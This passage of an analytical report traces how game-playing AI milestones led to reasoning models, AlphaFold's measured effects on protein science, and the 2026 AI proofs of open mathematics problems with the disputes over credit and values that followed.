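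This looks much like the stage at which AlphaGo's policy network played itself and learned from wins and losses. R1-Zero's developers also skipped human examples of reasoning, in case these limited what the model could discover, just as AlphaGo Zero skipped human games. But rewarding whatever came before a success is much older than AlphaGo, whose own paper cites a 1992 source for it. DeepSeek's version simplifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. OpenAI used PPO to train its program for the video game Dota 2, but the method came out of general research on reinforcement learning and was already available to the team.

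DeepSeek tried to copy the distinctive part of AlphaGo and reports that the attempt failed. The team split answers into short steps and ran a tree search over them, guided by a value network. A language model has vastly more possible continuations at each point than a chess player has moves, so the team capped the number it explored, and the search then got stuck on mediocre answers. Training a network to judge unfinished reasoning also proved very hard. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that this does not prove the approach hopeless. Later in the year, *DeepSearch* (2025) used tree search in training a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95% on mathematics tests, a record for its size, with less than a fifth of the computing time.

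OpenAI has published much less about its methods. *An Alien Mind*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), does not mention AlphaGo and traces the company's reasoning models to RLSlow, a project that produced its first convincing results in mid-2023.

Hassabis claims that AlphaGo had a wider influence. He calls AlphaProof the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture, which the technical record supports. He also says that the Gemini model that won Olympiad gold in 2025 used an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", but that phrase could mean anything from a shared algorithm to contact between researchers. He says that AlphaEvolve, an agent that looks for better algorithms, searches computer code just as AlphaGo searched for moves. AlphaEvolve has language models propose and revise programs, and keeps the ones that score well. This is a form of search, but most of AI involves search, so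 the similarity is weak evidence of AlphaGo's influence.

### Tools: what OpenAI kept from Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only part of the map. A game takes about 20,000 decisions, compared with 150 moves in Go. OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none on 13 April 2019.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they scaled up an existing learning method. Their network was 20 times the size of AlphaGo's and trained for 25 times as long, on up to 1,536 graphics processors at once. They used Rapid, a system that runs thousands of games in parallel and feeds the results to the machines doing the learning. While the Dota project was still going, OpenAI also used Rapid to train a robot hand.

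The team also learned how to keep one training run going for ten months. Whenever the game's publisher changed the rules or the team changed the network, they altered the existing network to fit the new conditions while still playing as it did before, rather than following the standard practice of starting again. They called this surgery and did it more than twenty times. The last new version of the game arrived eight days before the match with OG.

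The most valuable thing OpenAI took from Dota may have been a belief in scaling up existing algorithms with more computing power. In the podcast interview *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), Pachocki says that he and Sidor set out to do this "very naively", expecting to hit a barrier that would show them what was missing. They never hit one, and kept scaling for two years. His account could easily be colored by hindsight, but Sidor said something similar in November 2017, in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*. He said that most of the work was engineering, and that scaling up algorithms the team already had was usually the fastest way to improve.

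Pachocki writes that OpenAI learned this lesson around 2017, sought far more computing power than it had planned to use, and concentrated its research on a few directions that scaled well. Dota was only one influence, since Pachocki traces the lesson to self-play, robotics and, "in retrospect most notably", networks that model language.

### People: from Go to GPT-4

Before 2016 Pachocki was a theoretical computer scientist who thought machines capable of real reasoning were a long way off and would need much firmer mathematical foundations. He says AlphaGo forced him to reconsider. His school friend Sidor was studying robotics at MIT and thinking of dropping out. Sidor was already curious about deep learning, and says that after AlphaGo he knew he wanted to work on AI. DeepMind rejected his application, and he then went to OpenAI. Pachocki followed in 2017, and on his first day Ilya Sutskever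 asked whether he would like to work on Dota.

Pachocki led the training of OpenAI Five and later of GPT-4, according to a biography published by OpenAI (2023). Between the two, he led a team working on reasoning from 2019, according to The Org's *Jakub Pachocki*. When he became chief scientist, OpenAI (2024) credited him with helping to refocus the company on scaling.

Some of what he and Sidor did on language models was the same kind of work they had done on Dota. When they first looked at how OpenAI fed text to its models, they found that the batches were not properly random samples, though the training method assumes they are. They spent a few days designing a fix and a few more building it, and the models learned slightly better. Their two years of finding bottlenecks in Dota's enormous training run had prepared them well to notice the problem.

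Pachocki says AlphaGo changed his mind, though he might have ended up in AI anyway. Friends from programming contests were already at OpenAI, and one of its founders had been urging him towards deep learning since before the company existed. His account is one man's testimony nine years later, but it is the kind of evidence needed to show redirection because it identifies the demonstration, the person and what he would otherwise have been doing.

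Other researchers also moved between milestone projects. Sutskever helped build AlexNet, worked on AlphaGo's networks, and then co-founded OpenAI. Karen Simonyan competed for Oxford in the ImageNet contest and later co-wrote the MuZero paper. Oriol Vinyals led DeepMind's work on the strategy game StarCraft II and became a technical lead of Gemini.

### What stayed inside the games

Neither AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, nor OpenAI Five became a system that did anything except play games. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professional players 5–0 each, and by that autumn a later version ranked above 99.8% of human players. AlphaStar learned first from human games and then by playing against a league of its own variants.

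OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of Dota's 117 characters. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy and in what order, and the team used their own knowledge of the game to design its reward, which included points for things like collecting resources. A program that has to be modified whenever the game's publisher changes a rule is unlikely to carry over to a different task, such as running a warehouse. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, later said that the project had involved more Dota-specific work than was ideal.

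Meanwhile, OpenAI was also developing the approach behind GPT-4. In 2017 Sutskever, Alec Radford and a colleague trained a network only to predict the text of reviews, and found that it had learned to tell favourable ones from unfavourable ones without anyone labelling them. Pachocki thinks this is when language modelling began to capture meaning as well as grammar, and says Radford's line of work was fairly niche at the time. OpenAI unveiled GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, two months before the match against OG.

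Critics can reasonably say that games got the most attention while more important work was happening elsewhere, but it is harder to show that games held that work back. OpenAI paid for both, and its language models soon benefited from people and habits that came out of the Dota project. Reinforcement learning also needed the language models. DeepSeek found that its method did little for models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which began repeating themselves during long reasoning, and worked only once the underlying model was large and already well trained on text. On that evidence, more work on reinforcement learning in 2018 would not have produced a reasoning model.

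### A plan or a later account

Hassabis wrote in 2026 that he knew when AlphaGo won in Seoul that the technology was ready for "our real goal of accelerating scientific breakthroughs". Fast Company Middle East (2026) quotes him describing games as "a microcosm of something important in real life".

The AlphaGo paper, which he co-wrote and which appeared about six weeks before the match, is similar but vaguer. It ends by suggesting that programs might now match people in "other seemingly intractable artificial intelligence domains", but does not mention proteins, proofs or matrix multiplication. It also stresses that AlphaGo learned by general-purpose methods, whereas Deep Blue relied on a handmade evaluation function. So the intention to build something general was there from the start, and DeepMind pursued it with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero.

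The retrospective is also selective. It leaves out AlphaStar, which occupied a large team for years after the technology was supposedly ready for science. It puts AlphaFold first among AlphaGo's consequences, although AlphaFold 2 does not use AlphaGo's tree search. DeepMind seems to have had a real ambition in 2016 and to have worked out how to achieve it along the way.

### Why Go gave more than chess

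Shannon's reasons for choosing chess apply equally to Go, which also has exact rules and an undisputed winner. But chess programmers could write down roughly what a good position looks like and rely on faster hardware to improve play, so they did not need programs that learn. This approach failed in Go, where programs had to be selective about which positions they examined, as McCarthy had pointed out. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. Although nobody had needed AlphaGo's method to win at chess for fifty years, AlphaZero later showed that it works very well there too.

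Timing matters too, because a hard test cannot lead to a new method before the technology it needs exists. By 1994 a neural network had taught itself to play backgammon better than people, but similar networks remained weak at Go, even on small boards. AlphaGo needed the large image networks that ImageNet had made credible in 2012, and the hardware to run them.

A method could spread beyond Go without a famous victory. Silver and colleagues note that by 2012 Monte Carlo tree search, the previous big advance in computer Go, had spread to scheduling, planning and other problems. At that time, no program using it could beat a professional on the full board without a head start. Researchers adopted it because it worked on problems where nobody could write a good evaluation function, which are common.

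The match added an audience, and at least some of it cared how AlphaGo had won. Pachocki says he might not have found beating the best Go players so compelling if it had been done with cleverer hand-written rules of thumb. He changed fields because DeepMind had guided a search with a kind of network used for recognising pictures.

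## Did the science gain? Protein folding

Protein structure prediction is the best example of a milestone that was worth reaching for its own sake. DeepMind's methods for Go proved useful elsewhere, but hardly anyone outside computing needed a stronger Go player.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is cheap to read because DNA encodes it. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that finding a protein's shape by experiment costs around $100,000 or more and takes months or years of work. Biologists have hundreds of millions of sequences but have found shapes for fewer than one in a thousand of them this way.

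A computer cannot find a protein's shape by trying every possible one. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, trying them all would take 10^34 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10^18 seconds.

### How CASP works

John Moult and others founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994. Every two years, laboratories that have found a protein's structure but not yet published it, or are about to find it, give the organisers the protein's sequence. Teams typically have three weeks to send in a prediction. Independent assessors, who cannot compete in the part of the contest they judge (CASP, 2026), then compare the predictions with the experimental result. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped assess the 2020 contest,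 call it "doubly blind" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. Predictors do not know the answers, and assessors see group numbers, such as DeepMind's 427 in 2020, instead of names.

The main score is the Global Distance Test (GDT). Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one as closely as possible and measure how far each amino acid in the chain (each residue) is from its true position. They measure in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, roughly the width of a small atom. GDT is the average of four percentages, the shares of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of the right place:

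GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Here are two invented predictions for a protein of 100 residues.

| Residues placed within | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Å | 60 | 0 |
| 2 Å | 80 | 10 |
| 4 Å | 90 | 50 |
| 8 Å | 95 | 100 |
| **GDT** | **81.25** | **40** |

Suppose the five residues that A misses form a loose tail, 40 Å from where it should be. An alternative measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares every error before averaging, so the tail alone gives A an error of about 9 Å. B's error cannot exceed 8 Å, so B would rank first even though A is nearly right and B is imprecise throughout. GDT ranks A first because the tail lowers its score by only five points. CASP assessors have long treated a GDT score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy.

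### AlphaFold and the contests since

Hill and Stein report that the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. DeepMind entered in 2018 with AlphaFold and averaged nearly 60, then averaged nearly 90 with AlphaFold 2 in 2020. The figures for 2018 and earlier are close to those usually quoted for the hardest targets alone, so the improvement over all targets was probably less steep, though still very large. Assessors also rank teams by adding up how many standard deviations each prediction is above the average one. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives DeepMind a total of 244 and its closest competitor 92. Moult said that "in some sense" the problem was solved.

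AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on evolutionary data. It compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from many organisms and looks for positions that tend to change together. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to fit, so positions that vary together are probably close. DeepMind trained the network on known structures to predict a protein's shape from these patterns. In July 2021 DeepMind released the code and about 365,000 predicted structures for free, and a year later it expanded the collection to more than 200 million.

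In 2022, teams using AlphaFold's methods made large gains on complexes (several molecules fitted together). By 2024, the scores for single proteins had almost stopped rising. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, explain that most predictions already agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. Predictions for RNA, a relative of DNA, were poor unless a similar structure was already known. More than 30% of the complexes were also very hard to predict, especially antibodies attached to their targets. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that each group got only about a quarter of these hard complexes right.

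The organisers built the 2026 contest around those failures. Its first results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. 毛 and 杨 (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin won several categories. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best structure.

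### What remained of the folding problem

AlphaFold 2 predicts only a protein's final shape, although news outlets ran headlines saying that AI had solved protein folding. It does not explain how a real chain finds that shape so quickly among Levinthal's 10^47 possible shapes.

Proteins also move as they work, and they bind to other molecules. Mohnen and Gans (2026) point out in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that questions about this movement and binding, unlike the prediction of a static fold, have "no clean computational statement". That made them harder to turn into a contest, and AlphaFold is correspondingly weaker on them. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) found that when a protein can take more than one shape, AI programs often predict the alternatives inaccurately, with low confidence or not at all.

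Even the static predictions need checking. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the residues AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. According to Berkeley Lab, the team that made the comparison concluded that predictions are best treated as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

Taking AlphaFold's 2020 scores to mean that AI understood protein folding was the same kind of mistake as taking Deep Blue's victory to mean that it could think. The mistake about folding mattered less, because biologists can use a correct structure however the program arrived at it.

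### What biologists did with the predictions

The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years trying to learn how sperm and egg cells fuse. Her laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein with no known role in reproduction. The prediction led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together recognise Bouncer, and further experiments supported this.

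To find out how common such cases are, Hill and Stein looked at 61,638 experimental structures that laboratories deposited in the public archive between 2017 and early 2024. Deposits did not fall after July 2021, although a fall would be expected if AlphaFold were replacing experiments. Laboratories kept starting new projects, and leading journals kept publishing the results. This could mean that experiments still supply something predictions lack, or only that specialists prefer to continue the work they were trained for.

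AlphaFold changed how researchers determine protein structures by experiment. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its structure from the resulting pattern. Starting from a similar known structure saves a lot of effort. Before AlphaFold, researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points more often for proteins with a known relative than for those without one. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points. For proteins without a known relative, more than half of the starting structures that researchers named were AlphaFold predictions.

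Hill and Stein then measured the effect on the rest of biology. AlphaFold added a great deal of information about most of the 546,646 proteins in their sample, but little about the 8% or so whose structures were already solved. The solved proteins could therefore serve as a comparison group. Studies of landmarks in AI itself nearly always lack one. Because the solved proteins started with at least nine times as many papers each, Hill and Stein compared growth rates. After 2021, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 2024 the difference was 35% to 40%. Papers about the unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, which makes it the most likely cause.

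They found no similar shift in early drug research, measured by laboratory tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. That result is uncertain, since the data are noisy and drug companies do not publish much of this work. Researchers may also not look for a drug against a protein until biologists have worked out what the protein does.

Two other studies disagree about whether experimenters shifted toward novel proteins. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. For a protein predicted with high confidence throughout, deposits rose by 41% and follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and most of those were of proteins similar to known ones. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, looked at the whole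 archive over time. The share of work on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the earlier trend.

The studies conflict partly because they define novelty differently. Sun and colleagues count a protein as novel if it shares less than 70% of its sequence with any solved protein, while Mohnen and Gans measure distance on a tree of related sequences. A protein that shares half its sequence with a solved one is therefore novel by the first definition but may be in a well-explored area by the second. Sun and colleagues' estimate also assumes that the old decline would have continued in a straight line. So it is still unclear whether AlphaFold widened the search for new structures. There is better evidence that it widened research that uses structures, since both Sun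 and colleagues and Hill and Stein found more work on neglected proteins there.

Mohnen and Gans also found that much of the growth in follow-up work came from structures that show a protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule. Experimenters moved towards the questions AlphaFold 2 had left open. This shift looks like a gain, but Mohnen and Gans warn that structures with entirely new folds became rarer, which would leave future AI systems with less varied data to learn from.

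There is much less evidence on funding. These studies count structures, papers and drug tests, so a rise in papers on neglected proteins does not show that public funders moved grants towards them.

### Whether AI narrows science

A much larger study in *Nature* points the other way. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, using a language model to identify the 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

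To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another model to place every paper in an abstract space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then measured how wide a region each of many batches of papers covered. The region was 4.63% narrower for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI work were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to scientists using AI where data are plentiful, and they found almost no link with funding priorities. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

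The result applies to AlphaFold only in part. It covers every kind of AI, including statistical methods decades older than AlphaFold, and it compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers can be more alike than the rest without making science as a whole narrower, particularly when they are only 0.75% of the total. Unlike most of these tools, AlphaFold also supplies information where there was little. Sun and colleagues argue that a tool draws scientists towards new topics if it helps most where evidence is scarcest, and towards familiar ones if it helps most where data are already plentiful.

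The finding fits DeepMind's choice of problem better than it fits what biologists did afterwards. AI could tackle protein structure because experimenters had spent fifty years filling a public archive. Its roughly 130,000 distinct structures would have cost $13 billion at $100,000 each. RNA has far fewer known structures, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is the main reason deep learning does badly on it. Companies looking for the next scientific landmark are likely to prefer fields with similar archives, whether or not those fields have the most important questions.

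### What CASP had that tournament chess lacked

Tournament chess also had exact scoring and decades of public competition, so these features cannot explain why CASP did more for its science. One difference is that CASP's target was useful. Any honest method that raised a program's GDT score, however inelegant, gave biologists structures they could use, whereas faster search in a chess program only improved its play.

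Blind assessment also made the result easy to trust. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (December 2026), Ouyang discussed reports that general AI models now beat the best automated methods of the early CASP contests on the same task. Ouyang argues that the models are largely remembering the answers. Those answers have been public for decades, so a high score proves little, whereas nobody could have memorised the structures that AlphaFold 2 predicted in 2020.

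Finally, the researchers who needed the structures ran the test, so they could change it. CASP's organisers moved the contest to antibodies, RNA and moving proteins when single proteins became too easy. They also require every team to describe its methods, and they bar teams that do not from speaking at the conference. McCarthy, by contrast, could only propose new rules when speed began to decide chess tournaments.

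CASP is not completely independent of DeepMind. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, sits on its advisory board. DeepMind also made a one-time gift to support the contest for about 12 months, according to a forum post by boboviz (2025) relaying reporting by the news site STAT. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath raised similar concerns, but OpenAI owned most of the benchmark's problems and had seen the solutions. CASP's answers come from dozens of separate laboratories, with 56 groups contributing in 2024.

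CASP alone does not explain AlphaFold's success. The contest had run for 24 years before DeepMind entered, and progress was slow for most of that time. But it gave DeepMind a well-defined problem and a test whose results biologists believed at once.

### DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs after 2020

DeepMind had already turned to science when it first entered CASP in 2018, but it has made science a much larger part of its work since its victory in 2020. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli describes a search for "root node" problems, bottlenecks that hold up much other research. One result is GNoME, a program that predicts new stable materials. In 2024 Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction.

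Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs within Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2021 to design drugs with AI. It worked with DeepMind on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new investment, which brought its total to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). This is the clearest case of AlphaFold attracting investment, though the company was still preparing its first clinical trials five years after its founding.

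Isomorphic Labs has also moved away from the openness that made AlphaFold 2 useful to biologists. In February 2026 it reported that its new drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how small molecules bind to proteins. The engine is proprietary, so a laboratory like Pauli's cannot download its predictions and try them on a protein that no drug company is interested in.

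## Did the science gain? Open problems in mathematics

In 2026 AI companies moved from Olympiad problems, whose answers the setters already know, to famous unsolved problems. That raised the question of whether a proof nobody understands is as useful to mathematicians as AlphaFold's structures are to biologists.

The move took only a few months. In May OpenAI released a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company found it while evaluating an unreleased model. In July OpenAI proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for half a century. It timed the announcement to the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.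 Later that month Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, about which polynomial formulas can be run backwards, with an example short enough to fit in a tweet. Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* reports that a few days later Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, told the field's largest congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices".

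Open problems make better demonstrations than Olympiad papers because nobody can leak the answers and a solution is new knowledge. But the results are a poor measure of ability, because the company picks the problems and can announce only the ones it solves. On 1 September Epoch AI launched a benchmark to correct for this. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 open problems that every system attempts with the same budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). A week later OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

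### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with velocity *u* and pressure *p*, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∆*u* + *f*

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up the forces on it: pressure differences, viscosity (internal friction, of strength ν) and an outside force *f*, such as stirring. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowing up. No real fluid can do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

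OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the effort began after the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set their new model, in training since 28 August, to work on all the problems still open. It ran as many separate agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions to the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can blow up. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful findings between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. Axios' *OpenAI's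 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

OpenAI's own dated account is unusually direct evidence of redirection. The company gives a rival's rumoured success as a reason for the effort and says it took computing power from other problems to pursue it. But it also cites its model's sudden improvement, so it might have tried the Millennium problems soon anyway.

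### What the prize asked for

The Clay Institute offers the prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that smooth flows stay smooth forever when the external force *f* is zero, A in unlimited space and B in a box that repeats. Statements C and D say that in the same two settings, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a blow-up. OpenAI proved C and D. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms that spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as it shrinks, so that its total energy stays finite. The terms in the equation grow without limit but almost cancel, leaving a force that remains smooth.

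According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts write the problem without *f*, the external force, because they assumed it made no difference. They wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself. OpenAI's proof does not answer that, because C (blow-up with a force) and A (no blow-up without one) can both be true. The method may not extend to the unforced case, since it depends heavily on the force. The proof met the prize's terms but left open much of the question about fluids that the prize was meant to represent.

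"Loophole" is a slightly harsh word for this, because the problem's wording plainly allows an outside force. Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had noticed this before any AI system did. OpenAI's solution for the Euler equations uses no outside force, so it answers the question as experts usually ask it. The company also says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### The dispute over credit

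The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had spent about a year developing Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's idea with the help of language models. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations with a force can blow up. Scientific American reports that they had checked the proof in Lean, but that the models' English explanation was barely readable. They were rewriting it, step by step, for other mathematicians when OpenAI heard about their work.

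OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge on 6 September. OpenAI says it believed that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered a joint announcement recognising their priority. Buckmaster said in a public statement that OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper acknowledging its model, with Alpöge left out for working at a competitor. Buckmaster threatened to tell the press, and alleges that someone from OpenAI replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" The pair posted their result at 11:58 pm on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own the next day.

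Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and had thought their prompts were private. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and nobody accessed specific user data. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company's Euler proof works by quite different means, according to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, but that its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

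The agents could have reached that method honestly. OpenAI had asked some groups to prove C and D, which allow a force, and the stored copy of the internet probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. To check this, outsiders would need to go through the 2.7 million messages the agents sent while working on the problem. Either way, Buckmaster and Alpöge lost the chance to announce first, partly because they had stopped to make their proof understandable.

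### The October release

By 21 September the same model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company published its results in bulk. Reports of the size of the release differ because some count papers and others count problems, and OpenAI often wrote several papers on one problem. The official announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no totals and refers readers to an online repository. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the repository four days later. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the same figures as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer for papers, problems and attempts.

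| | Number | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | |
| Papers released | 722 | |
| Problems with a result | 372 | |
| Solved in full | about 234 | 63% |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 | 21% |
| Complete proof in Lean | about 156 | 42% |

The model therefore got a result on about 9% of the problems it tried and solved about 6% in full. OpenAI says the results took an average of only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from one prompt to one agent.

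Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. They also point out that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in the Lean files matched the original problems. Lean can check only that a proof establishes the statement it is given, so a person has to check that the statement is the right one. The difficulty of doing so varies by problem. The statement of the best-known result in the release, about the Riemann zeta function, takes nine lines and uses a standard definition.

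### From part of the strip to the whole of it

The zeta function holds information about how prime numbers are spaced. Its important zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie in a strip of complex numbers whose real parts run from 0 to 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that they all lie on the middle line, where the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's October paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. This ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip, whereas earlier mathematicians had ruled them out only in a narrowing sliver.

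On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's models, of the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error in the standard estimate of that number to about 10^21, or one part in 18, while the Riemann hypothesis limits it to about 10^12, or one part in 18 billion.

According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take twenty months.

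Number theorists had long proved theorems on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, and those many theorems now hold unconditionally. Beyond that, the mathematicians learned little that they did not already believe. Many had hoped that a proof would show them why the hypothesis was true.

Another result from that week is useful even to people who never read the proof. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, measures how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger. The school method has an exponent of 3, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 8. Strassen's method, the starting point for AlphaTensor's search, multiplies it by 7. Many experts were confident that the true value of ω was 2, which would have reduced the factor to about 4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, explains that OpenAI has now proved that ω is exactly 9/4, a factor of about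 4.8. The October release showed that methods can get that low, and a paper dated 24 November proved that none can do better, so computer scientists who had hoped to reach 2 now know to stop looking.

### The Fields medallists' argument

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration opposing how AI companies were using mathematical problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The declaration's argument has five steps.

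1. The purpose of mathematics is understanding, and solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it.
2. The proxy used to be reliable. Solving a famous problem took new ideas, and other mathematicians then explained and simplified them until students could learn them from a textbook.
3. AI companies use the problems as benchmarks. Their systems produce answers without that long process, and the companies often announce them in a rush, with no proper write-up and too little credit for earlier work.
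4. New ideas last only if mathematicians develop them and teach them to others, and students become mathematicians partly by working on problems.
5. Mass-producing answers may therefore turn the tool against its purpose, using up the problems without producing the understanding.

The opening three steps amount to Goodhart's law. A solved problem was good evidence of understanding until solving problems became the target. Exceptions before AI were rare. One came in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians felt they had learned little from the proof. The events that followed support the third step well. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic released a proof on 23 November that two classes of algebraic problem, called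 VP and VNP, are different, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day.

The last step, that mathematics will end up worse off, is the hardest to establish because it goes beyond the claim that solved problems will be less informative. The medallists hedge it with "may" and "could", and also write that AI could speed up real mathematical understanding, depending on what the people who control it decide.

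The declaration refers to misaligned goals, which is more accurate than saying that the companies lost sight of their own goals. OpenAI set out to show how capable its models were, and it did. As in computer chess, people with a different purpose took over a task that others had been using to learn something.

### Bessis's version

David Bessis, a former research mathematician who founded a machine-learning company, had made a related argument in April that puts more of the blame on mathematicians. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) separates "official math", the chain of axioms and proofs, from "secret math", the intuitions that let people find and use them. Mathematicians say they value understanding, but in his account definitions earn "zero points", explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems.

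His main example is his own career. He thinks his second-best result is a theorem that was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions. The definitions were the real innovation, and they later appeared in a 700-page book. He never submitted the paper containing that theorem to a journal. He made his name with another paper, which used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture.

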